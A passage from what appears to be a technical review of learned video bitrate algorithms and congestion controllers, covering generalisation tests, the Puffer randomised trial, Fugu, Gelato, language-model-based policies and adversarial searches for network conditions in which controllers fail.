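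Genet does not claim to prepare a policy for conditions outside the training range. In *NetLLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it in two such settings. It scored 5.2% lower than model predictive control with an unfamiliar video, and 5.9% lower when bandwidth changed more often than in training. In the second setting, Genet sometimes picked high bitrates just as bandwidth became scarce, and it caused more rebuffering than any other algorithm tested.

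*SABR* (2025) proposes another way to handle a wide range of conditions. The policy first learns to copy example decisions from many kinds of network. Reinforcement learning then refines it, starting from a reasonable policy instead of a random one.

### What makes a network unfamiliar

Researchers usually test generalisation by training on one dataset and testing on others with different names, sources and average speeds. He and Liu (2026) argue in *NSMA* that these differences do not show how hard the test is.

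Researchers trained Pensieve and MERINA on one set of 3G traces. MERINA uses meta-learning, which trains a policy on many tasks so that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one. Both policies beat RobustMPC on the training traces and on US broadband traces, where throughput had a different average and variance.

He and Liu then shuffled the training traces, which kept the average and variance the same but removed the order. For example, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and 1, 5, 1, 5, 5, 1 contain the same numbers, but a slow second usually follows another slow second only in the first. On the shuffled traces, both learned policies lost their advantage and scored about the same as RobustMPC. The policies had probably learned to use the correlation between throughput at one moment and the next.

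He and Liu call such properties "trace texture". They recommend that researchers report how throughput changes over time in each test set. They also want results from throughout training instead of only from the version with the best training score, because that version may depend most on patterns peculiar to the training traces.

He and Liu's other tests suggest that ordinary statistics still matter. They ran the policies on 4G and 5G traces that averaged 40 and 523 Mbps, respectively. Throughput in these traces was about as predictable from one moment to the next as in the familiar ones, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.90, but Pensieve and MERINA fell far behind the hand-written rules. The likely reason is that these networks were much faster, which their average throughput shows. The shuffling test shows that two datasets with the same average and variance can differ in difficulty, but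 not that these statistics are useless as a warning.

He and Liu's own design, NSMA, builds a hand-written rule into the policy. At every step, the rule picks a bitrate, and a trainable layer turns that choice into 128 numbers. NSMA combines these with the 128 numbers that the neural network has computed from its usual inputs, and the final layers choose the bitrate from the result. The rule therefore influences the decision without controlling it. The simplest version adds the two sets of numbers. The full version learns how to mix them depending on the situation.

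On five sets of traces with speeds similar to those in training, the simple version scored 0.831 on average and the full version 0.848. RobustMPC scored 0.803, MERINA 0.799 and Pensieve 0.782. These scores use a rebuffering weight of 4.3. The next table shows scores for two other weights, calculated from the same average results.

| Algorithm | Bitrate (Mbps) | Rebuffering per chunk (s) | Bitrate change per chunk (Mbps) | Score, μ = 2 | Score, μ = 4.3 | Score, μ = 10 |
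|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustMPC | 1.462 | 0.116 | 0.159 | 1.07 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Pensieve | 1.271 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| NSMA, full version | 1.337 | 0.090 | 0.103 | 1.05 | 0.85 | 0.33 |

RobustMPC ranks first with a weight of 2 and last with a weight of 10. Each algorithm would behave somewhat differently if its designers adjusted it to the new weight. Still, a lead of a few percent at a weight of 4.3 is weak evidence of which algorithm viewers would prefer.

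The choice of rule made little difference in a simpler version of the network, where three rules gave scores between 0.80 and 0.82. The way the network used the rule mattered more, and one arrangement made the policy worse. He and Liu believe that the rule helps because it organises the network's internal representation. As evidence, they report that much of this organisation disappeared when they gave the network the rule's choices in shuffled order. But shuffling also removes the information about what the rule would do in each situation, so the test cannot show whether the rule helps by organising the representation or by supplying that information.

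On the 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi traces, the hand-written rules did best, and NSMA was the only learned policy that came close to them. NSMA clearly beat RobustMPC on the shuffled traces. These results are more modest than the claim in He and Liu's summary that NSMA beats every leading competitor on unfamiliar networks.

They also ran each algorithm for 27 sessions in an ordinary web video player. NSMA's average score stayed positive, while every competitor's, including RobustMPC's, fell below zero. They attribute the drop to request delays, buffering behaviour and other factors that the simulator omits. The exact ranking is uncertain with so few sessions, but every algorithm's score dropped.

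### Language models as bitrate policies

Wu and colleagues tried to improve generalisation by starting from a large language model, a neural network already trained on huge amounts of text. They adapted the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 to choose bitrates. A small added network converts throughput, chunk sizes and buffer level into the kind of numbers the model normally uses to represent words. They replaced the usual output layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with one that assigns a probability to each available bitrate, so the model can't select a bitrate that doesn't exist.

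Wu and colleagues froze the original model and trained these new parts along with a set of extra weights equal to 0.31% of the model's parameters. The training data came from recordings of existing algorithms. For each recorded decision, the model learned to predict the bitrate from the situation and the total reward that followed. In use, the program specifies a high total reward, and the model picks a bitrate that should lead to it.

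In familiar conditions, the adapted model scored 14.5% to 36.6% higher than Genet, model predictive control and a buffer-based rule. In unfamiliar conditions, it scored 3.9% to 24.8% higher than Genet. It also did best in tests over real networks. When the researchers trained the model from random weights instead of pre-trained ones, performance dropped sharply. They conclude that skills learned from text, such as finding patterns, carry over to networking. The drop may also have occurred because a model this large needs more data than these recordings provide to train from scratch.

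The model needs 29 gigabytes of memory and takes 0.1 to 0.3 seconds to choose a bitrate. The delay is tolerable when each chunk lasts several seconds. Mao and colleagues found that an extra 100 ms per decision lowered Pensieve's high-definition score by only 3.5%. The memory is a bigger problem, since few phones or televisions could hold the model. A smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 7 gigabytes and 0.04 seconds and still beat the other algorithms, but one with 0.35 billion parameters did worse than all of them.

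*ReForge* (2026), a second paper by He and Liu, uses a language model differently. It keeps a collection of existing bitrate policies unchanged and uses a set of readable rules to choose which policy picks the next bitrate. When the service encounters a new kind of network, the language model receives the results of the current rules and of every policy, then rewrites the rules. Because the model only revises the rules, the player does not have to wait for it before each chunk.

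Each revision must pass an acceptance test in a simulator that replays past sessions exactly. He and Liu want the rules to improve on new networks without getting worse on any network they already serve. They evaluated the system on nine real-world datasets that arrived one at a time. The test can protect viewers only on networks that the recorded sessions represent well, and any error in the simulator carries over to the test.

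## Randomised trials with real viewers

In a randomised trial, a streaming service randomly assigns each visit to one of several bitrate algorithms and compares how well the video plays. The connections are real, and with enough viewers the groups differ systematically only in the algorithm. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) reports such a trial on Puffer, a website the team built at Stanford University to stream live television for free.

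### The Puffer trial

The team attracted viewers with online advertisements and paid some people to take part. Between January 2019 and February 2020, 63,508 registered users watched 38.6 years of video. The main comparison covers about eight months of that period and includes 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of video, divided among five algorithms. The site did not tell viewers which algorithm they were assigned, and every session in the comparison used BBR for congestion control.

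A high bitrate does not guarantee a good picture, because some scenes need much more data than others. Yan and colleagues therefore measured quality with structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the compressed picture with the original. They expressed it in decibels (dB), where a higher value means a closer match.

| Algorithm | Average time on site (minutes) | Picture quality (dB) | Time stalled | Change in quality between chunks (dB) |
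|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based rule | 32.1 | 16.56 | 0.19% | 1.11 |
| Model predictive control | 30.8 | 16.61 | 0.22% | 0.79 |
| RobustMPC | 31.0 | 16.01 | 0.12% | 0.98 |
| Pensieve | 31.6 | 16.26 | 0.17% | 1.05 |
| Fugu | 33.6 | 16.64 | 0.13% | 0.74 |

The buffer-based rule, the simplest of the five algorithms, did surprisingly well. Pensieve's picture quality was 0.30 dB lower than the rule's, and its small advantage in stalls was within the margin of error. RobustMPC, which Pensieve had beaten in its designers' tests, had the fewest stalls but the worst picture. Only Fugu, the team's own algorithm, beat the buffer-based rule on both measures. The absolute differences in stalling are small, as 0.19% is about seven seconds per hour and 0.13% is just under five.

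Most viewers had connections fast enough for any of these algorithms. Connections slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of the stalls.

The comparison put Pensieve at some disadvantage. Its reward includes bitrate, and it delivered the second-highest average bitrate of the five. The other four algorithms were designed to favour high SSIM and were given the SSIM of every version of the upcoming chunks. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Pensieve might do better with this information. They did ask Pensieve's designers for advice, trained six versions and used the one that performed best in manual tests.

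Pensieve's result might also have been due to training on data unlike Puffer's traffic. To test this, the team retrained Pensieve on throughput traces from Puffer and ran another month of trials in early 2020. The retrained version did better than the original but still significantly worse than the buffer-based rule and Fugu.

### How Fugu works

Fugu plans with model predictive control but replaces the throughput forecast with a neural network. An ordinary forecast gives one throughput figure, which implies that a chunk twice as large takes twice as long to arrive. Fugu's network instead predicts the transfer time for a chunk of a given size. Its inputs are the size of the proposed chunk, the sizes and transfer times of the last eight chunks, and statistics from the server's TCP software, such as the RTT and the congestion window. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of transfer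 time, from under 0.25 seconds to over 9.75 seconds.

The planner gives each version of a chunk the score

Q − |Q − Q′| − 100 × max(T − B, 0),

where Q is its quality in decibels, Q′ is the quality of the previous chunk, T is the transfer time and B is the number of seconds of video in the buffer. The planner weights every possible transfer time by its probability and finds the plan for the next five chunks with the highest expected total.

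For example, suppose the buffer holds three seconds and the last chunk had a quality of 17 dB. Another chunk at 17 dB scores 17 if it arrives in time. A smaller chunk at 16 dB scores 16 − 1 = 15 and is sure to arrive in time. If the larger chunk has a 5% chance of taking four seconds, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 100 × 1 = 5, which lowers its score to 12, so the smaller chunk is better. This risk is lost if the forecast includes only the most likely time. When Yan and colleagues tested a version of Fugu with that kind of forecast on Puffer, its stall rate was five times as high as Fugu's.

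Fugu's network learns from records of past downloads, each of which includes the actual transfer time. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gives this time a higher probability. This is supervised learning, because each example comes with the correct answer. Fugu does not use reinforcement learning, because its network makes no decisions and receives no reward. Engineers can check each prediction as soon as the chunk arrives.

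Training Fugu on records from Puffer's own viewers was essential. A version trained in a network emulator did far worse on Puffer than every other algorithm. The team retrained Fugu every day on the previous two weeks of data, but versions trained up to 11 months earlier did just as well.

### Why small differences take years of video to detect

Only 24,328 streams on Puffer, or 4%, stalled, and the lengths of their stalls varied enormously. Together these streams spent 7.9 days stalled, an average of 28 seconds each. If they had all stalled for the same amount of time, the roughly 4,900 stalled streams per algorithm would have been enough to measure each algorithm's stall time to within about 3%.

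Even with at least 2.5 years of video for each algorithm, Yan and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals of ±13% to ±21% of that algorithm's stall time. The intervals are wide because the data have heavy tails. A few extremely long sessions and severe stalls make up a large part of the total, and which algorithm gets them is a matter of chance. Even two identical algorithms would have noticeably different averages until each had streamed a great deal of video.

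This kind of uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the amount of data. With ten days of video per algorithm instead of 2.5 years, the intervals would be almost ten times as wide, and the margin of error would be larger than the stall time. Yan and colleagues estimate that even a year of video per algorithm would not be enough to reliably detect a 20% reduction in stalls. Elsewhere they estimate that detecting a 15% difference in performance takes about two years of video, which looks optimistic for stalls given the width of their intervals.

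Earlier papers claimed gains of 3% to 25% from recorded traces or real-world tests lasting hours or days. Live tests that short cannot establish gains of this size unless the effect varies much less than stalls on Puffer do. Pensieve's live tests played a video ten times per algorithm on each of three real networks. At Puffer's stall rate, only about one of each algorithm's thirty plays would have stalled. Pensieve's main tests avoided this problem by running every algorithm on the same traces, so no algorithm got better network conditions by chance. But those results hold only for networks that resemble the traces.

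A draft by Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019), based on 8.5 years of video, reported that viewers with Fugu stayed 10–20% longer than those with other algorithms. The final paper, which used 13.1 years of video and corrected analysis software, gives 5–9%. The extra viewing time comes entirely from sessions of more than three hours, about 4% of the total, and the team does not know what causes it.

The same noise makes it hard to train a policy by reinforcement learning on live viewers. Training has to detect how a slight change in a decision affects the reward, and on a site like Puffer that effect would be too small to distinguish from the differences between connections. Large companies have far more data. Puffer served about 60 streams at a time, so it needed 12 days to collect two years of video. Yan and colleagues understand that YouTube serves more than 60 million at a time, which would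 produce the same amount in about one second.

### Trials on commercial platforms

*Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a week-long trial of a learned bitrate policy on Facebook's website, covering more than 30 million video sessions. Compared with Facebook's existing hand-written algorithm, the new policy raised the average bitrate by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4%, and viewers watched 0.2% more video. On connections slower than 0.5 Mbps, the bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%.

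The gain in bitrate is well established, since it appeared on every day of the trial. The overall reduction in stalls is less certain, and Yan and colleagues consider it no larger than statistical noise. Both effects are far smaller than the gains Pensieve's designers had reported two years earlier. Mao and colleagues, two of whom helped design Pensieve, suggest this is because most people in the trial had well-connected computers, while earlier studies had concentrated on mobile and unstable networks. They add that the policy had little room to improve on the existing algorithm because both received the same information.

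Mao and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator that replayed more than 100,000 traces from Facebook's viewers. The policy's reward depended heavily on which trace it got, so they ran it several times on the same trace and compared each result with the average for that trace. Any difference was then due only to the policy's choices. This method raised the final reward in training by about 12%.

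They also had to choose the reward's weights for bitrate and stalls. They wanted to improve on the existing algorithm in both respects, so they had no fixed exchange rate between the two. An automatic search trained policies with different weights and looked for the best video quality that did not increase stalls by more than 5% in simulation. From the results, the researchers picked policies that reduced stalls the most. The company thus set the acceptable outcomes and used the search to find the weights, whereas Pensieve's designers fixed the weights in advance.

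Facebook did not put the trained neural network into its video player. The researchers noticed that the policy's decisions were almost linear, so they replaced it with the formula

target bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × buffer level + c,

where a, b and c are constants fitted to the network's choices. The player picks the highest available bitrate below the target. Engineers can understand and check this formula much more easily than a neural network. In simulation, the replacement increased the average stall rate by 0.8% and the 95th percentile by 8.9%, so the simplification cost the most in sessions that were already going badly.

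The live trial therefore tested a three-constant formula derived from a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. A linear policy trained directly did worse than the existing algorithm. The large network apparently helped find a good rule, even though a much simpler rule could then express most of what it had learned. Mao and colleagues write that, for a policy this simple, searching directly for good constants is currently more practical than reinforcement learning.

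More recent platform trials also report small gains. *Towards User-level QoE* (2025) describes LingXi, a system that adjusts how cautious an existing bitrate algorithm is for each user. In one test, the algorithm picked the highest bitrate whose expected download time was below a set fraction of the buffer, and LingXi adjusted that fraction. Over ten days on 8% of a platform's traffic, the bitrate rose by 0.103% and stall time fell by 1.287%, with standard errors of 0.015 and 0.103 percentage points. Puffer could not have detected effects this small. *PIRA* (2025) tested a system that switches between content delivery networks during a video, in a two-week trial with 450,000 users. The system reduced stalls and start-up delays and kept the average bitrate within 0.4% of the platform's existing method.

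### How replayed traces mislead

To learn why their results differed from earlier ones, Yan and colleagues repeated the kind of emulation Pensieve's designers had used. On replayed broadband traces, Pensieve had the fewest stalls and model predictive control had the best picture. On Puffer, model predictive control had the most stalls of the five algorithms, and Pensieve was in the middle. The traces covered a different range of speeds from Puffer's connections, but replaying traces also introduces error.

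Smaller chunks get lower throughput because TCP needs time to reach full speed. Pensieve's designers had observed this effect, but a simulator that replays a trace ignores it. Suppose a connection can carry 8 Mbps and each download loses 0.2 seconds while TCP speeds up. A chunk of 1 megabit then takes 0.325 seconds, and the trace records a throughput of about 3.1 Mbps. A chunk of 8 megabits would take 1.2 seconds, but a simulator that replays the recorded 3.1 Mbps calculates 2.6 seconds. If the buffer held two seconds of video, the simulator would report a stall that would not have happened.

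The error depends on which algorithm recorded the trace. If the algorithm requested small chunks, the trace understates how fast large chunks would download, and a policy trained on it would be too cautious. A trace from an algorithm that requested large chunks overstates how fast small ones would download.

*CausalSim* (Alomar, 2022) presents a simulator that corrects for this bias. It estimates the hidden condition of the network at each moment and how that condition and the player's choice produce the observed throughput. It can then calculate the throughput a different choice would have produced. This is like filling in a table with a row for each moment and a column for each possible choice, where only one entry in each row is known.

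Puffer's random assignment provides the extra information needed for this. Because each session gets its algorithm at random, the underlying network conditions should have the same distribution in every group. If one group records lower throughput, its algorithm's choices must be the cause. CausalSim searches for a model in which the hidden conditions are equally distributed across the groups.

Alomar tested CausalSim on real and synthetic datasets, including more than ten months of data from Puffer. On average, its errors were 53% smaller than those of an expert-designed simulator and 61% smaller than those of a model trained by ordinary supervised learning. It led to different conclusions about bitrate algorithms than the biased simulator did, and a live deployment supported CausalSim's conclusions. The method needs data from a randomised trial. Few researchers outside large companies can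 collect such data, but Puffer publishes its data.

### A reinforcement-learning policy that did well on Puffer

The retrained Pensieve's failure suggested that training on familiar traces might not be enough for reinforcement learning. *Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the mix of traces was the problem. Most connections on Puffer are fast enough to play the best quality without difficulty, so a policy learns little from them. If 4% of traces are hard enough to cause a stall, a random batch of 16 traces has about a 50% chance of containing none.

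The Plume system changes how often each trace appears in training. It calculates many statistical features of every trace, keeps the most informative ones and uses them to group similar traces into clusters. It then samples rare but important clusters more often. A simple version gives the clusters fixed weights. Another updates the weights during training to favour clusters in which the policy scores badly or seems able to improve.

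Patel and colleagues used Plume to train Gelato, a bitrate policy based on Pensieve's design. Gelato's reward uses SSIM instead of bitrate, and its inputs include recent stalls and the size and SSIM of every version of the next five chunks. They trained it in simulation on 40,000 traces from Puffer and ran it on the site from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison that covered 58.9 years of video. The comparison also included BOLA, a hand-written rule, which was tuned with CausalSim. According to *Implementing BOLA-BASIC on Puffer* (Marx, Yan and Winstein, 2020), the streaming industry uses BOLA widely, including in a reference player that the BBC and others use as the basis for their own.

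The next table converts the differences that Patel and colleagues report into comparisons with the buffer-based rule.

| Algorithm | Stall time, buffer-based rule = 100 | Difference in picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based rule | 100 | – |
| Fugu (version of February 2019) | 86 | +0.03 dB |
| BOLA tuned with CausalSim | 76 | −0.13 dB |
| Gelato, random choice of traces | 42 | +0.14 dB |
| Gelato, traces chosen by Plume | 19 | +0.15 dB |

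Gelato's results are strong evidence that a policy trained by reinforcement learning can beat both hand-written rules and Fugu with real viewers. Chance is unlikely to explain such large differences over this much video. But Gelato's quality varied more from chunk to chunk than Fugu's, by 0.77 dB compared with 0.53 dB.

Plume accounts for only part of the improvement. Even when trained on randomly chosen traces, Gelato had less than half the stall time of the buffer-based rule and nearly the same picture quality as the Plume version. Gelato's new reward, inputs and network design must therefore matter a great deal, which supports the suggestion that Pensieve did poorly on Puffer because it did not take SSIM into account. In simulation, Plume also improved Pensieve, but not enough to match Gelato. The live trial used only the best of four training runs for each version of Gelato, so it does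 not show how much of the gap between them came from luck in training. In simulation, Plume also did better when the researchers averaged all four runs.

Gelato learned from ordinary replayed traces, without CausalSim's correction, so the error in such traces does not always ruin a policy, at least when the traces come from the service that will use the policy.

### The same policies in other places

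Puffer sends all its video from one server at Stanford to viewers in the United States. Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues (*Into the Wild*, 2025) tested whether Puffer's results hold elsewhere. They placed servers in São Paulo, Zurich, Mumbai and Ohio and paid 11,156 people from 93 countries to watch for an average of just under three minutes each. They compared both versions of Gelato with Fugu and the buffer-based rule, assigning the algorithms at random as Puffer does.

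In Puffer's data for March 2025, both versions of Gelato still beat Fugu, and the buffer-based rule came last. But in the new trial, the version of Gelato trained with Plume had 3.8 times Fugu's stall rate, and the other version had 3.6 times. Both stalled more than 3% of the time in São Paulo. The buffer-based rule stalled about as little as Fugu but delivered a worse picture.

Hoffman and colleagues call these results preliminary. They collected 510 hours of video, about five days per algorithm, and only 20 of those hours came from Mumbai. By Puffer's standards, this is far too little to detect a 15% difference, but the stall rates differed more than threefold. Short sessions also give more weight to the start of playback, when the buffer is still empty, which may explain part of the contrast with Puffer.

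Puffer's audience may also have become easier to serve. Fugu's stall rate fell by about half between February 2019 and February 2025, although the tested version did not change. Hoffman and colleagues think that viewers with poor connections gave up on the site while those with good connections kept returning. Faster home connections could also have contributed. Either way, recent Puffer data contains few examples of bad networks for training or testing a policy.

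The stall rates of the two Gelato policies had about ten times the variance of Fugu's across the test locations. Hoffman and colleagues attribute Fugu's lower variance to its combination of a learned predictor and a hand-written planner. Fugu also uses TCP statistics that Gelato does not receive, and the trial did not test which difference made Fugu more reliable.

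## Tests that search for bad conditions

Gelato's weakness in São Paulo was found only because a second team happened to put a server there. Researchers can also search for conditions in which an algorithm fails. In *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019) proposed using reinforcement learning to find such conditions for both video streaming and congestion control.

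In such a test, a second agent, the adversary, controls the network while the algorithm under test runs unchanged. At each step, the adversary observes how the algorithm is doing and sets the next conditions, such as the link's bandwidth. The adversary's reward rises when the algorithm does badly. Researchers limit the adversary, for example to a range of bandwidths and a maximum rate of change, because otherwise it could cut the link.

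Fixed traces miss many failures because they weren't chosen to test a particular algorithm. An algorithm may handle every bandwidth and every delay in a test set and still fail when a certain drop in delay follows a certain rise in bandwidth. Testing every sequence is impossible, since even ten bandwidths and ten delays at each of ten steps give 10²⁰ sequences. An adversary gets a score for each sequence it tries and concentrates on the kinds that have already made the algorithm perform badly.

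### Separating mistakes from hopeless conditions

A poor result proves little if no algorithm could have done better. Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026), in *AdvNet*, therefore score each set of conditions by comparing the tested controller with a reference, which may be another controller or the link's capacity. For measures where more is better, the score is

(reference − tested) / the larger of the two.

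If a link falls to 1 Mbps and both controllers deliver 0.9 Mbps, the score is 0. If one controller delivers 90 Mbps and the other delivers 9 Mbps, the score is 0.9, and the slower controller's low throughput was avoidable.

According to Ahmed and colleagues, who include all five members of Gilad's 2019 team, the 2019 search ran in simulation and compared algorithms with a model of the best achievable performance. It found conditions in which video and congestion-control algorithms fell far short of that optimum. Gilad and colleagues attribute such failures to design assumptions that the network does not meet, or to details of an algorithm's implementation. They explicitly sought conditions in which good performance was feasible, but *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) describes their method as a search for low reward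 that often leads to outages no algorithm could handle.

### Failures in hand-written controllers

Ahmed and colleagues applied their search to 17 hand-written controllers from the Linux kernel. The search could set the bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and the latency between 5 and 100 ms, and hold each setting for 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. It used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and randomly alters the most damaging sequences found so far. The algorithm scored on average 23% higher than random sampling in the same time, so even random changes exposed many weaknesses.

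The team compared each controller with the other 16 under two definitions of performance, one based on throughput alone and one that also counted delay. In 448 of the 544 comparisons, the search found conditions in which the tested controller did worse. Every controller lost clearly to at least one other.

The team found worse conditions when it varied latency directly. In the worst of these, Cubic left 46% of the available throughput unused, BBR 79% and Vegas 85%. When the team instead described the link by the times at which it could forward a packet, without varying latency directly, the figures were 30%, 14% and 27%. Changes in latency were important, but part of the difference arose because the second description is harder to search.

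One of BBR's failures came from a bug in Linux. After a sudden fall in latency, newer packets overtook older ones, and the receiver kept requesting a packet it already had. The search did not find the bug in a newer kernel.

The team also searched for harm to competing flows, using a score that matches Ware and colleagues' definition of harm. They found conditions in which Cubic took almost all of the link's bandwidth from BBR, and others in which BBR did the same to Cubic. In these tests, a flow abruptly dropped to sending one packet at a time and did not recover. BBR's developers acknowledged the problem. None of the studies discussed here ran this kind of search on a learned controller.

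### Failures in Pensieve and Sage

Hè and colleagues searched for conditions that maximise regret, which is the reward of the best reference algorithm minus that of the learned policy under the same conditions. For Sage, the reference algorithms were BBR, Cubic and NewReno. They ran each of the four controllers on its own copy of an emulated link and changed all the copies at the same time.

A gap found this way is a lower bound on what the policy loses, because an ideal controller would do at least as well as the best of the three. Hè and colleagues prove that the gap falls short of the true worst case by at most ε + δ, where ε is how far the search is from the best result it could have found and δ is how far the reference is from ideal. Neither number is known in practice, so the method can prove that a failure exists but cannot rule out a worse one.

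Under the conditions the search found, Sage scored on average 63.8% below the best reference, compared with 1.7% on ordinary traces. In one case, on a fast link that lost packets intermittently, BBR kept the link nearly full, while Sage slowed down sharply after each loss and delivered 94% less. The Sussex tests had found Sage resistant to random loss, but only compared with Cubic and BBRv3, which both slowed down severely at the high loss rates used in those tests.

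Pensieve's typical mistake was to choose bitrates that its buffer and recent throughput could not sustain when bandwidth dropped. The test compared it with an "oracle" that calculates the best bitrates several steps ahead. If the oracle knows the future bandwidth, as its name suggests, part of the gap between them comes from information that no real player could have.

This search covered only conditions in which the learned policy, Sage, loses to BBR, not the reverse, so it cannot show which kind of controller is more robust.

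### A comparison of learned and hand-written controllers

In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained adversaries against both kinds of controller. The learned controllers were Orca and Canopy, a related design that uses the same reward and adds formal verification to its training. The team fixed the link delay at 10 ms and the buffer at two BDPs, and measured utilisation and queueing delay.

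In the first test, the adversary falsified the controller's reading of the minimum RTT without changing the network. At first, the adversary's reward was the negative of Orca's. This made the results hard to compare, because some controllers lost throughput but also had shorter queues, which is a trade-off rather than a clear failure. The team then rewarded the adversary for reducing utilisation and penalised it when queueing delay fell below its normal level. They trained each adversary on four simulated bandwidth traces and tested it on 14 others.

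| Controller | Utilisation, true readings | Readings off by up to 5% | Readings off by up to 50% | Queueing delay, true readings and up to 50% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 19.2 and 22.2 ms |
| Orca | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 4.3 and 4.2 ms |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% | 2.9 and 2.7 ms |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 6.0 and 6.3 ms |

With the larger errors, utilisation fell by 2.6 percentage points for Canopy, 7.7 for Orca, 10.6 for Vegas and 14.7 for BBR. On recordings of real mobile links, the two learned controllers, Canopy and Orca, again lost the least, but Vegas lost more than BBR.

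Canopy's small loss may be due to its queue, which is normally at least three times as long as any of the others'. The link therefore still has packets to forward when Canopy briefly sends too little. Other traffic would also have to wait in that queue.

In the second test, the adversary varied the bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps. Without further limits, it jumped back and forth between the extremes, which would defeat almost any controller, so the team capped the average change per step at 48 Mbps over a short window. That cap is still half of the full range, which makes for a very unstable link. The team kept the most damaging trace for each of six controllers and replayed all six traces on every controller. For comparison, they used ten random traces with the same limits.

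| Controller | Random traces | Trace built against it | Worst of the six traces | Largest fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 89.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 7.0 |
| Orca | 95.6% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 12.1 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 16.7 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 83.6% | 80.3% | 18.4 |
| Cubic | 94.5% | 86.8% | 75.7% | 18.8 |
| TCP LP | 85.6% | 75.4% | 56.0% | 29.6 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last column that learned controllers are generally more robust, but the other columns weaken this conclusion. Cubic lost 7.7 points on the traces built against it, while Orca lost 10.1 on the traces built against it. Cubic ranks below Orca only because a trace built against Vegas hurt Cubic more than its own traces did. The adversary trained against Cubic had failed to find anything as damaging, so the searches may also have missed worse conditions for Orca and Canopy.

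On the trace designed to make Orca perform badly, Cubic used 95.4% of the link with 51 ms of queueing delay, while Orca used 85.5% with 62 ms, so Orca's poor result was avoidable. Cubic also beat Orca on both measures on the trace designed to make Cubic perform badly. Orca had higher utilisation on the other four traces, but its queueing delay was higher on all six.

TCP LP had the largest fall, much of it because the protocol behaved as designed. It is meant for background transfers and gives way as soon as delay suggests congestion. As the bandwidth rose and fell, a queue built up over several cycles until TCP LP cut its window sharply and then had to rebuild it slowly.

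Chen and colleagues found that the learned controllers adjusted their windows less smoothly than Cubic, so smoothness does not explain why they did better. On one trace, their measure of window changes was 6,545 for Orca and 7,149 for Canopy, compared with 180 for Cubic. They think these large, fast changes help the learned controllers follow the bandwidth, and plots of Orca and Cubic on the same trace fit this explanation. They did not test how such changes would affect competing flows.

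### Why the Sussex tests gave a different result

In the Sussex tests, Orca did much worse than Cubic and BBRv3 when capacity and base RTT both changed every ten seconds. In Chen's tests, it held up better than most hand-written controllers. These results are compatible because Chen and colleagues never changed the link delay. Mazilu and colleagues attribute Orca's poor performance to an outdated record of the minimum RTT, which cannot arise while the base RTT stays constant.

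The test with falsified readings comes closer to this situation, but its errors were limited to 50%. If the base RTT rises from 20 to 120 ms, a recorded minimum of 20 ms is 83% too low. Even with the smaller errors in the test, Orca lost almost 8 points.

This also helps explain why BBR did worst in one study and second best in the other. BBR remeasures regularly, so it soon corrects an outdated value after a real change in the path, but this doesn't help when an adversary falsifies the measurement. If the measured value is half the true one, BBR aims to keep half as much data in transit.

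Chen and colleagues expected link delay to matter less than bandwidth and left it for future work. The Sussex results and the searches by Ahmed and colleagues suggest that delay matters a great deal. However, Ahmed and colleagues found that fast changes in latency can also severely impair hand-written controllers, including Cubic and BBR. A fair test would let an adversary vary bandwidth and latency against both learned and hand-written controllers.

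Orca is the only learned controller that both teams tested. The Sussex group did not test Canopy, and Canopy's small losses on a path with constant delay do not show how it would respond to a change of route. Chen and colleagues did not test Sage or Astraea, and the search by Hè and colleagues shows that at least Sage can fail badly. The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that Orca and Canopy lose less utilisation than several older controllers under some rapid changes in bandwidth when the base RTT stays constant.

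Utilisation also does not measure harm to competing flows. Orca starved Cubic in the Sussex tests with the smallest buffer. Chen's tests used a buffer ten times as large relative to the bandwidth-delay product and did not measure competing flows' throughput.

### Retraining on the conditions found

Gilad and colleagues also proposed training on the conditions the adversary generates. Chen and colleagues did this with Orca, continuing its training with the same reward and drawing an adversarial trace 20% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise. On the trace built against the original Orca, utilisation rose from 85.49% to 91.66%, and queueing delay fell from 62 to 58 ms. Cubic, which involves no training, still did better on both measures.

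On ordinary simulated traces, utilisation rose by one point, but queueing delay increased from 14 to 21 ms. The result depended heavily on the proportion of adversarial traces.

| Share of adversarial traces in retraining | Utilisation, random traces | Utilisation, adversarial trace |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Orca) | 95.6% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 69.6% | 88.7% |
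| 80% | 33.7% | 90.4% |
| 100% | 34.2% | 57.2% |

At 10%, retraining made Orca worse on both kinds of trace. At 100%, the retrained version did far worse than the original even on the adversarial trace. This erratic pattern suggests that chance in training plays a part, and several training runs at each setting would show how large a part. The team chose 20% after comparing these results, so the reported gain may be somewhat larger than a fresh test would show. They also report two utilisations for the 20% version on random traces, 90.8% and 94.7%. The higher figure supports their claim that retraining barely affects normal performance, but the lower one means a loss of almost five points.

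They do not report training a new adversary against the retrained Orca. The higher score therefore shows only that Orca copes better with a known problem, and a new search might find another one just as serious.

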